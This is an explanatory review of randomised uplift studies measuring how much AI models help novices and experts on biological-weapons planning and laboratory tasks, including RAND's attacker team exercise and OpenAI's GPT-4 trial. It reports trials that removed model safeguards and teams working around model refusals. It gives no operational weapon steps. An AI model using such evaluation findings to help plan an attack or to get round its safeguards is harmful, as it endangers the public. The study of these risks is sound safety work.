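# How much AI models help novices and experts with biological weapons tasks: uplift studies from 2023 to 2025 and after

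## What uplift studies measure and who counts as a novice or an expert

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with similar people who do not, on tasks that bear on some risk. Researchers have run such studies in biology since 2023, because governments and AI developers worry that a chatbot that knows virology or genetics well could help someone make a biological weapon. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from having a model as well as the internet. A model could help an untrained person do work that was previously beyond them, or help a scientist who lacks only some specific know-how. Whether a newer model appears to help novices or experts more depends heavily on how researchers measure the help and whom they call a novice. In the same data, one measure can show greater uplift for novices and another can show greater uplift for experts.

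### The basic design

Uplift studies take their design from clinical trials. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign some of them access to the model, set everyone the same tasks and compare the scores. People who choose to use AI tools may also be younger, keener or better at searching, and random assignment spreads such traits over both groups. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), researchers randomly gave half of 50 biology experts and half of 50 students access to the model GPT-4, while the rest had only the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) randomised whole three-person teams. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) randomised only part of their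 sample. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next.

The comparison group in an uplift study may search the web but may not use an AI model. Without this internet-only control, researchers can show only that a model supplied something relevant, which a search engine might also have supplied. Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise without such a control in 2023, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) rightly lists it as giving no controlled estimate of uplift.

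Keeping the control group away from AI has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now build AI into their results, and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours or swap notes with people in the other group. Zhang and colleagues had control participants search through a tab that leaves out AI summaries. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network during the eight-week laboratory trial they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), and let people read online forums but not post. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them changed no conclusion. Any AI help that reaches the control group makes the two groups more alike, which biases a study towards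 finding no uplift.

Grading is blind when the people who score the work do not know who had a model. Gupta and colleagues had staff remove remarks that would have revealed this, and Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. Participants still know whether they have a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectation alone may affect their scores. Blinding also does not stop graders from rewarding length. OpenAI saw longer, more detailed answers from people with GPT-4 and could not tell whether they had found more information or had just written more down.

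Researchers apply the design to written knowledge tests, to planning trials (participants only write plans or protocols, which specialists grade) and to laboratory trials (participants do the physical work). The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift figures directly across these formats.

### Why a model's own test score is not uplift

Developers also test models alone on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A high score is evidence of what the model can produce when asked the right question, but it doesn't show what a given person would get from the model, or how much of that they could have found by searching.

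An automated test can underestimate or overestimate how much people get from a model. OpenAI expected people to get more from a model than an automated test does, because they can tailor their questions, correct mistakes and follow up. Hong and colleagues give reasons to expect less. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, and still has to do the laboratory work by hand. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do alone and what a person gets from it, and measuring it requires a study with human participants.

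Not everyone uses the word "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists several inconsistent definitions. One is OpenAI's occasional use of the word for the improvement from one model version to the next, which does not involve human performance.

### Ways to state a gain

Suppose accuracy on a test is 5% in the control group and 17% in the group assisted by a model. The absolute gain is the assisted score minus the control score, or 12 percentage points. The relative gain is the assisted score divided by the control score, or 3.4.

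Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. The odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, without the model and 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.205, with it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 3.9.

The 5% and 17% are the rounded accuracies in Zhang and colleagues, who describe novices with models as "4.16× more accurate". That 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of correct answers, and rounding is enough to explain why it differs from 3.9. Gupta and colleagues, in their table of earlier studies, report it as a gain in accuracy. This mistake matters little when both accuracies are low but much more when they are higher, as the experts' row in the table below shows. All the scores in that table are invented.

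| Group | Internet only | With a model | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Experts | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Novices have the larger relative gain, experts have the larger absolute gain, and their odds ratios are nearly the same. In absolute terms, the tier difference (the uplift of experts minus the uplift of novices) is 10 points. Relative gain is also sensitive to the starting score. If the novices in the control group had scored 5% instead of 10%, their relative gain would have doubled from 3 to 6, while their absolute gain would have risen from 20 points to 25.

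None of these measures shows whether anyone's work became good enough to matter. To measure that, researchers set a threshold and compare the share of people who reach it with and without the model; the change in that share is called the threshold crossing. OpenAI set its threshold at 8 out of 10 for accuracy and also tried others, since in principle only a 10 meant success at a step. The choice of threshold can determine which group appears to benefit. If everyone in the table scored exactly their group's average, only the experts would appear to benefit at a threshold of 70%, and only the novices at 25%, because the experts were already above 25% without the model. Gupta and colleagues set a rule in advance for the size of the gain: a difference counts as material if it is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, covers at least a tenth of the scale, and appears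 both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one.

Absolute gain and threshold crossing deserve more weight than relative gain in judging danger, because relative gain can be large merely because the novices started near zero. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because their baseline is high, but that a modest improvement could matter more for them because they have the staff and laboratories to use it. The review therefore recommends separate figures for each level of expertise.

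Measuring uplift separately for novices and experts takes many participants. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, and 25 people in each group had access to GPT-4. If scores vary equally within the four resulting groups, estimating the difference in uplift between experts and students as precisely as overall uplift would take about four times as many participants. OpenAI says that even its full sample of 100 could detect only very large effects.

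Researchers disagree about whether uplift studies should test for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for these studies and recommends a rich description of how a model changes what people do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. OpenAI observes that standard tests guard mainly against false alarms, while a missed danger may do more harm. Description may well be better for explaining why a model helps, but determining who gains more requires numerical estimates with accurate uncertainty intervals.

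### Where the studies draw the tiers

Roughly, a novice has little or no training in the biology under test, and an expert has a PhD or equivalent research experience in biology. There are several levels of training in between, and researchers have separated novices from experts at different levels.

The people with the least expertise have no background in biology. Zhang and colleagues recruited ten of them, from fields like English, philosophy and political science. Their other 47 participants had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python, but the researchers counted all 57 as novices because they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

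Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied people at the next level of training. Participants needed at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in the life sciences. The researchers left out complete beginners because such people could not act on a model's guidance, and skilled people because they can manage without it. They also say that including experts would inflate the measured effect. This does not follow in a randomised trial, because the control group would have the same prior skill and subtracting its results would cancel that out. Their better argument is that most developers' safety rules concern whether a model *newly* enables someone. That is reasonable, but a study designed around that question cannot show whether experts gain more.

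OpenAI also required its students to have taken at least one university course in biology. The students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

People with more education in biology don't always have more laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues defined novices as people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half of their 153 participants came from biological fields, and most were undergraduates. A biology graduate who had never worked in a laboratory would count as a novice in their trial but would be too skilled for the one at Amazon.

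Among people with PhDs, expertise depends on whether their speciality fits the task. A plant geneticist is an expert by most definitions but may know little about viruses. OpenAI's experts had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, but each of the five tasks dealt with a different process, so hardly any of them can have specialised in all five. The match was closer on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical questions, where virologists answered questions in their own sub-areas. They worked without a model, however, so their scores are a baseline for comparison and can't be used to estimate how much a model helps a specialist.

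Mouton and colleagues deliberately mixed the tiers within teams. They suggested that each team include a strategist, at least one member with biology experience and one who knew language models. Three extra teams lacked biology experience, but all three had access to a language model, so there is no internet-only team with the same background to compare them with.

### Refusals

Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and scores don't distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. On one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues scored every refusal by a model working alone as zero. The effect of refusals is less visible in a human trial, where participants lose time or give up on the model and go back to searching.

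In OpenAI's trial, any lead of experts over students could come from the model as well as from expertise, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts used a research-only version that answered directly, while the students used the standard version and spent a good deal of time dealing with its safeguards. A loose text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. An AI classifier found a narrower gap, with 28 responses for students and 17 for experts. OpenAI chose this arrangement because about half the students used language models daily and very few of the experts did.

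Later researchers often removed the safeguards for all participants. Anthropic did so in a 2025 planning trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. Hong and colleagues ran their models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Such trials estimate how much help people could get if the safeguards failed, while trials of ordinary commercial models estimate how much the public can get now. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before release, and its developers then added protections and tested it again, so the first results do not describe the released model.

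### Studies and models, 2024 to 2026

The evidence is older than its publication dates suggest. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, but their trial ended in August 2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39.

- January 2024: Mouton and colleagues, two unnamed models from summer 2023.
- January 2024: OpenAI, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the research-only variant.
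- 2024: Anthropic, Claude 3, including a version without training to refuse.
- 2025: Anthropic, in its system cards (the reports a developer publishes with a model), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, then Claude Opus 4.5.
- December 2025: *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a system that handled video, voice and text.
- February 2026: Zhang and colleagues, mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini Deep Research and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 from halfway through.
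- February 2026: Hong and colleagues, the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and other GPT-4 models, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added late.
- 2026: Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview.
- July 2026: Gupta and colleagues, an unnamed pre-release model.

Newer models have superseded all those that researchers tested up to 2025. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. None of the listed studies used these models.

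## Why better models could favour novices or experts

Experts' gains from AI models should start to grow once the models pass expert parity, the point at which a model working alone scores as well as human experts on a test. Below that point, a model gives experts little because they already have much of the knowledge it offers, while novices still have a great deal to learn from it. Simple arithmetic therefore suggests that experts will gain more as models improve beyond parity, contrary to the argument that they will gain less. Whether they then gain more than novices depends on how much of the model's ability each group can draw out.

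### Two invented cases

The numbers in this illustration are invented. An unaided novice scores 0.10 on a test marked from 0 to 1, and an unaided expert scores 0.40. Three successive models, working alone, score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, so models catch up with the expert somewhere between the first and the second.

In the full-use case, everyone ends up with their own score or the model's, whichever is higher. The 0.30 model raises the novice's score by 0.20 but doesn't help the expert, who already scores higher than the model. The 0.60 model brings both people to 0.60, and the 0.90 model brings both to 0.90. The expert gains nothing before parity. After parity, each further improvement in the model helps both people equally, so the novice's total gain stays 0.30 larger, which is the gap between their unaided scores.

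If the novice can get only half of the model's score while the expert still gets all of it, the novice reaches 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 with the three models.

| Model alone | Novice's gain, full use | Novice's gain, half use | Expert's gain, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With half use, the novice gains more than the expert from the weakest model, the same amount from the 0.60 model, and less from the strongest. This case differs from full use only in the novice's elicitation gap. With the 0.90 model, the novice scores 0.45 less than the model does alone, while the expert matches the model.

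Whether the novice or the expert gains more depends on the model's own score, *m*, and the share of it that the novice draws out, *k*. Above parity, the expert gains *m* − 0.40 and the novice gains *km* − 0.10 (provided *km* is more than 0.10). The expert therefore gains more when *m*(1 − *k*), the part of the model's ability that the novice fails to use, is more than 0.30, the expert's head start. At *k* = 0.5 this happens when the model scores above 0.60, and at *k* = 0.6 when it scores above 0.75. If novices can draw out 70% or more, the expert never gains more, because the model would have to score more than 1.

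The contrast is sharper if work must score at least 0.80 to succeed. Neither person then succeeds with the two weaker models. With the 0.90 model, both succeed in the full-use case, but only the expert succeeds in the half-use case. The half-use novice fails despite having a larger relative gain than the expert, 4.5 against 2.25.

Both cases assume that people choose between their own work and the model's as a whole. An expert who can check answers one by one might do better. If the expert and the 0.30 model make independent mistakes, and the expert always recognises a correct answer, the expert fails only when both are wrong, which happens on 42% of the questions (0.60 × 0.70). The expert's score then rises from 0.40 to 0.58, even though the model alone scores lower than the expert. People can also do worse than in either case if they trust a wrong answer or overrule a right one.

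### How measured expert uplift could shrink

If better models tend to raise experts' gains, a ceiling effect could explain why a study finds those gains shrinking. In a ceiling effect, measurable differences shrink as scores approach the highest value a test can record. An expert who scores 0.85 out of 1 unaided can gain at most 0.15, however good the model is, while a novice who starts at 0.30 can gain up to 0.70. As models improve, novices' gains on such a test would keep growing after experts' gains had levelled off. Only a harder test, on which unaided experts do badly, could show whether experts had anything left to gain.

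A stronger control group also shrinks the measured gain. If experts with only the internet improve from 0.40 to 0.60, the gain from the model that lets experts score 0.90 falls from 0.50 to 0.30, even though the model hasn't changed. How to interpret that fall depends on why the control group improved. If ordinary web pages and search tools had got better, the model would be adding less to what people can find anyway, but if AI answers had leaked into the search results, the fall would be an artefact.

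Comparing a new model with the previous one can hide a growing gain. Moving from the 0.60 model to the 0.90 model adds 0.30 to the expert's score. If the next model scores 0.95, moving to it adds only 0.05. A developer that called these steps "uplift", as OpenAI sometimes has, would report a fall from 0.30 to 0.05, even though the expert's advantage over using the internet alone rose from 0.50 to 0.55.

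Expert uplift could also actually shrink if experts spend more time checking a model's answers than the model saves them, or if they make good answers worse by editing them. Experiments in ordinary work have found signs of both.

### Gains by skill in ordinary work

Economists and AI researchers have measured who gains from AI in several jobs outside biology. The earlier results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents who received a conversational assistant at different times. The assistant helped them resolve 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The earlier working paper (Brynjolfsson,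 Li and Raymond, 2023) reported a gain of 34% for novice and low-skilled agents, 14% overall, and almost no gain for experienced agents.

They also found suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the best agents' practices to everyone else. Such an assistant gives the best agents little beyond their own methods, so it corresponds to the invented cases at or below expert parity. The best agents' small gains match what the full-use case predicts at that level, but they don't show how much these agents would gain from a model that outperforms them.

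Consultants showed a milder version of the pattern. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) compared consultants who had GPT-4 with a control group. The working paper came out in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). The working paper reports that, on 18 realistic consulting tasks the model could handle, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. Performance rose by 43% among consultants who had started below the average and by 17% among those who had started above it.

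These are relative gains, so the same absolute improvement looks larger for people who start low. The absolute gains would be equal only if the stronger consultants had started about two and a half times as high as the weaker ones. That gap seems too large for colleagues at one firm, so the weaker consultants probably gained more in absolute terms too.

Neither experiment can show what happens as models improve, because each compared one AI tool with none. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) varied both the model and the skill of the worker. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no model, and had them translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The models differed in training compute, the amount of computation used to train them. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the average time per task by 12.3%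 and raised grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

Merali then split the translators by how quickly they had finished one task without AI. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half took 21.1% less time and the faster half 4.9% less, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). This is fairly direct evidence that better models can favour less skilled workers, but every participant had at least a year of professional experience, so the slower half were not novices in the sense that matters for biology. Speed on a single task is also a crude measure of skill, since a slow translator may just be careful.

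The fourfold difference is also partly due to how Merali calculated the percentages. In the regression table, each tenfold increase in compute saves the faster half about 21 seconds and the slower half about 90 seconds. These savings come to 4.9% and 21.1% only if both are divided by roughly the same time, about 425 seconds. If the slower half also took longer than that on the later tasks, as seems likely, they saved less than 21.1% of their own time. People who take longer can save more seconds, much as people with low scores can gain more points.

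In a follow-up with the same main title, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or none. On written analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7 and people with it averaged 4.34. Working alone, the models improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. But the people using them averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. Given the standard error, their scores could still have risen with compute, but by at most about 0.27 points per tenfold increase, roughly half the models' own rate.

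These results deviate from the rule behind the full-use case in both directions. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, close to the unaided human average, yet people who used them scored about 4.3, higher than either alone. People with the strongest models received drafts that would have scored 5 or 6 but handed in work that scored about 4.3. They had good reason to leave the drafts unchanged, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay.

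The half-use case assumes that experts can get everything a model can offer, but Merali's results make that doubtful. More than 79% of the participants had at least three years of experience in their field, yet they still had a large elicitation gap. If the same were true of biologists, their uplift would stop growing long before the models stopped improving. However, the published results are broken down by profession and type of task, so they don't show whether the most capable participants got more from the best models. Participants also used a plain text chat for tasks of less than an hour, and a scientist with weeks to question a model and check its answers could well get more out of it.

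As models improved, speed may have changed differently from quality, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Merali reports that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. That estimate includes people who had no model, coded as if they had one from November 2022, so part of the trend may come from having AI at all rather than a better model. Among people who had a model, the relation between training compute and time per task was not statistically significant.

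Experienced software developers are the clearest example of experts doing worse with AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

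The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. METR's confidence interval runs from about 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages*, a reanalysis from October 2026, estimates the slowdown at 18.8%. Using a method suited to small samples, it gets an interval of −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes zero.

The trial had no novices, but a developer can be an expert on one task and close to a beginner on the next. For about half the tasks, developers rated beforehand how familiar they were with the kind of work involved. Becker and colleagues found what they call moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on familiar tasks, but they warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. The developers' comments fit this pattern. One estimated that a task involving an unfamiliar tool would have taken three more hours without AI, while another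 said that no AI agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised piece of code.

The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. If they had judged its value correctly, they would have stopped using it whenever it slowed them down, and on average they would have lost no time. They probably kept using it because they overestimated how much it helped. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions, and in the screen recordings they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. An expert in any field who overrates a model could lose time in the same way, and a study that measures only the quality of the final answer would not detect the lost time.

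The slowdown may not have lasted. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. A change from slower to faster would be expected if experts gain only once the tools are good enough. But both intervals include zero, and METR regards the data as very weak evidence for the size of any improvement.

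The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The study therefore missed the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

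Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median estimates were that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. Such estimates cannot replace a control group, because the developers in the first trial greatly misjudged their own speed.

Newer work on customer support suggests that AI can still hinder the best workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved support agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved customers' problems, and that it disrupted the workflow of the top-performing agents.

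Skill with AI may matter separately from skill at the job. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment in education, attributes differences in who gains to how well people work with AI, meaning how well they state what they want, interpret the answers and refine them. Giving people some training and a structure for the task narrowed the spread of results without lowering the average. In the half-use case, training that raised the novice's share from 50% to 70% would be enough to keep experts from ever gaining more than novices. Two biology studies could therefore disagree about whether novices or experts gain more just because one of them taught its novices to use the model better.

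### Which tier matters more for catastrophic risk

The group that gains more on a test may not be the group that poses the greater added danger. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which recruited only novices, prompted a dispute about whether researchers are studying the right people.

Some argue that experts will get dangerous help from models earlier than novices will. Experts know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps. By the time an untrained person can complete an entire difficult procedure with a model's help, people with partial training may have been using similar models to get past obstacles for a long time. On this argument, developers who tie their safety rules to novice uplift could keep releasing more capable models throughout that period.

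In the invented full-use case, novices gain earlier than experts, and both reach the 0.80 threshold with the same model. In these invented cases, experts reach it earlier only when novices have a substantial elicitation gap or when experts can combine their own knowledge with the model's. Both conditions are plausible in biology, but whether they hold is an empirical question, and Merali's follow-up shows that professionals can also fail to make full use of a good model.

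Past attacks are another argument for concentrating on experts. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. A senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases show that some trained people want to cause mass harm. They are weaker evidence about who would try in future, because before AI models existed hardly anyone without training could get far enough to appear in the record.

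One argument for worrying more about novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of 200,000 people with biology PhDs. If intent and the harm from a successful attack were the same in both groups, a model would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as much as a novice's for experts to add as much risk.

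Success thresholds can produce ratios even larger than that one, so it is not decisive. If no novice can reach the threshold with a model's help, 300 of them add no more risk than one, but their number matters if each has even a slight chance. A model that raised each of the 300 novices' chances of success by one in a thousand would add 0.3 expected successes, while a model that raised the experts' chances by one in two would add 0.1. An average score is not enough to determine which group adds more risk, because the risk from novices comes from the few who do much better than the rest.

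Those who prioritize the risk from experts reply that an expert's attack would probably do more damage, and that the timing argument holds even if novices eventually pose the greater risk. A middle view is that the people to watch are those with a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI, because they outnumber PhDs and are better prepared than complete beginners.

The timing argument seems stronger for deciding what to measure now, because a warning is most useful before the larger group becomes capable. The numbers argument is a good reason to keep testing novices too, and to report how many reach a threshold along with their average score.

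Measuring expert uplift is difficult because experts differ so much. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of cell culture and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, so a small trial can easily end up with unequal groups. One proposed remedy is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with a model and a matched task without it, and so serves as their own control. METR's trials with developers used a similar comparison, but the second had problems because developers came to dislike working without AI. A crossover trial of virologists could have the same problem. Fixed tasks and higher pay, which METR is considering for its own studies, might help.

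## The first planning trials, run with 2023 models

On 31 January 2024, OpenAI published the first trial to test both experts and students. Experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but the difference could well be chance, and the two groups used different versions of the model. Six days earlier, RAND had announced the results of its own exercise, in which teams with a model wrote plans no better than those of teams with only the internet. Neither trial found a statistically significant gain, but both were too small to detect anything except a large effect, so calling them null results, as many readers did, is not quite accurate. OpenAI would have needed many times more people to compare experts with students.

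### RAND's team exercise

Mouton and colleagues had 45 researchers play non-state attackers in teams of three. RAND supplied 27 of them and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, the other 18. The main comparison covers 12 of the 15 teams, three in each of four scenarios that differed in the attackers' aims and resources. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on it.

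The researchers withheld the models' names so that readers would not judge particular products by isolated examples. Gupta and colleagues describe the exercise as a test of GPT-4, but the RAND report never says so. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objects that without the names nobody can relate the result to a given model's abilities.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the feasibility of each plan from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 meant "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". The panel used a Delphi process, in which experts score separately, discuss their reasons and then score again. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one who had given the highest.

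Mouton and colleagues defined a plan's viability score as the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other has a viability of 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3.0, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
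|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the four internet-only teams averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). This p-value means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

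With only 12 teams, the average effect is very uncertain. The scores in the table imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the results are consistent with the models making the plans either noticeably worse or noticeably better.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been statistically significant. A true gain of 1.0 would have produced a significant result only about half the time, and an 80% chance would have required a true gain of about 1.4 points. The researchers also say that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. The variation in scores suggests that this estimate is too low, and that an 80% chance of detecting that difference would take nearly 400 teams.

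Teams with a model scored lower on average than internet-only teams on biological feasibility, one half of the viability score (3.38 against 4.13, p = 0.37), but higher on operational feasibility, the other half (3.38 against 3.06). The largest gain was 0.88 points in operational feasibility, with LLM A (p = 0.14). None of these differences is significant, and nothing in them suggests that the models made up for missing knowledge of biology.

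The chat logs contain some possible reasons. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but in small pieces that the teams then had to check. The team with LLM B in the first scenario said it had got the information it needed from the model, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12. Like METR's software developers, these participants misjudged how much the model had helped them.

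The researchers offer another possible explanation. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer. Attack planning may also have been beyond the models of summer 2023. One weak comparison team also raised the models' average effect. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and both teams with models outscored it. Without that scenario, the average would have been about −0.56 instead of −0.22.

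Mouton and colleagues conclude that these models could not assist with planning a biological attack. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, with or without a model, which fits that conclusion but fits equally well with two other possibilities the report lists, that the participants were not skilled enough or the conditions not realistic enough to produce a good plan by any means. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the newsletter item that announced the result, went further and presented existing models as incapable of helping with such an attack. Walsh considers similar wording in the press release an overstatement, since the exercise tested only planning. The report itself is more careful, saying that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and noting that the researchers had not tested any model without safeguards.

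### Three teams with unusual skills

The other three teams in the RAND exercise all had a model and worked on the third scenario. Members of two teams had operational experience but little experience of biology or language models. Of these two, the team with LLM A scored 2.12 and the team with LLM B scored 1.25, an average of 1.69. The third team had LLM B and was highly experienced with language models, but lacked either biological or operational experience. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

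These scores show differences in skill between the teams, but not how much a model helped any of them, because none of the three had an internet-only comparison team with the same background. The two inexperienced teams might have scored even lower without a model, in which case it helped them. The third team, which was good at using AI, might have scored just as well without one.

The comparison also changes with the model. The inexperienced team with LLM A scored 0.25 points lower than the regular team with LLM A in the same scenario, but the inexperienced team with LLM B scored 1.99 points lower than its regular counterpart. Because there was only one team in each position, we can't tell whether LLM B was a worse tool for beginners or that team was weak.

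The score of 5.24 is also not quite comparable with the others. The third team started and finished late, so only four specialists instead of eight scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion and second round of scoring. Those steps lowered every other plan's score by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would bring 5.24 to about 4.7, below the best regular team's 5.11.

From the chat logs and conversations with the third team, Mouton and colleagues concluded that its biology score came mainly from diligent reading of the academic literature rather than its skill with AI, and that it had not relied on the model for the main parts of its operational plan either. They and Walsh both infer that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. That is plausible because the regular teams' scores vary widely, but it rests on three teams that the researchers added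 for their unusual backgrounds.

When teams differ this much, researchers comparing tiers need either many teams or teams matched closely on skill. RAND also put a biologist and an AI user together in most teams, so it is impossible to tell which of them the model helped.

### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI tested individuals, and randomised its 50 experts and 50 students separately into four groups of 25 so that it could estimate uplift for each tier. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each broad stage of creating a biological threat, and everyone did all five in random order. Participants had up to five hours, compared with up to 80 for each member of a RAND team. The median time was about three hours in both tiers, and only two people failed to finish.

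Graders gave each answer two main scores from 1 to 10. Accuracy measured whether the answer included all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out. An expert with a PhD in virology scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader provided a third check.

With GPT-4, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make either group faster, and participants who had it did not rate the tasks as easier. On two of the five tasks, however, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet.

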